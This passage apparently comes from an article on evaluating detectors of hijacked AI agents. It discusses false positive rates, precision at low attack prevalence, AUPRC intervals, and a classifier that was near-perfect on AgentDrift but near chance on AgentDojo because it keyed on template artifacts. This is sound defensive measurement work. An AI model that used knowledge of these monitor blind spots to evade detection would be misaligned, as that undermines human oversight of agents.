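| Hard negatives flagged | 60 of 500, or 12% (9% to 15%) | Assuming that the overall FPR applies to users who ask about sensitive subjects |
| Precision at stated prevalences | 30% at 1%, 4.1% at 0.1% | Taking precision on a benchmark as a forecast for traffic |

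This detector would have 98% precision on a balanced set with the same kinds of prompts. Based on the table, if a tenth of benign traffic resembled the hard negatives, the FPR would be 2.1%, and precision at 1% prevalence would fall from 30% to 17%.

The AUPRCs should have intervals as well. Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression had an AUPRC of 0.156 at 1% prevalence, with an interval from 0.121 to 0.261. They reweighted the full test set to reach each prevalence. An earlier version of their study discarded attacks instead, and its interval at 2% prevalence was about two and a half times as wide.

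A detector can do well on every entry in such a table and still fail on data from another source. Abbasi and colleagues also trained a classifier on the words in each AgentDrift session. It had an AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alarms on the 825 negative test sessions. Its AUROC was only 0.520, little better than chance, on recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo. They found that each kind of AgentDrift session had its own template. The text "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of benign training sessions but only 5% of attacked ones. Clues like this let the classifier separate the sessions without learning how a hijacked agent behaves.
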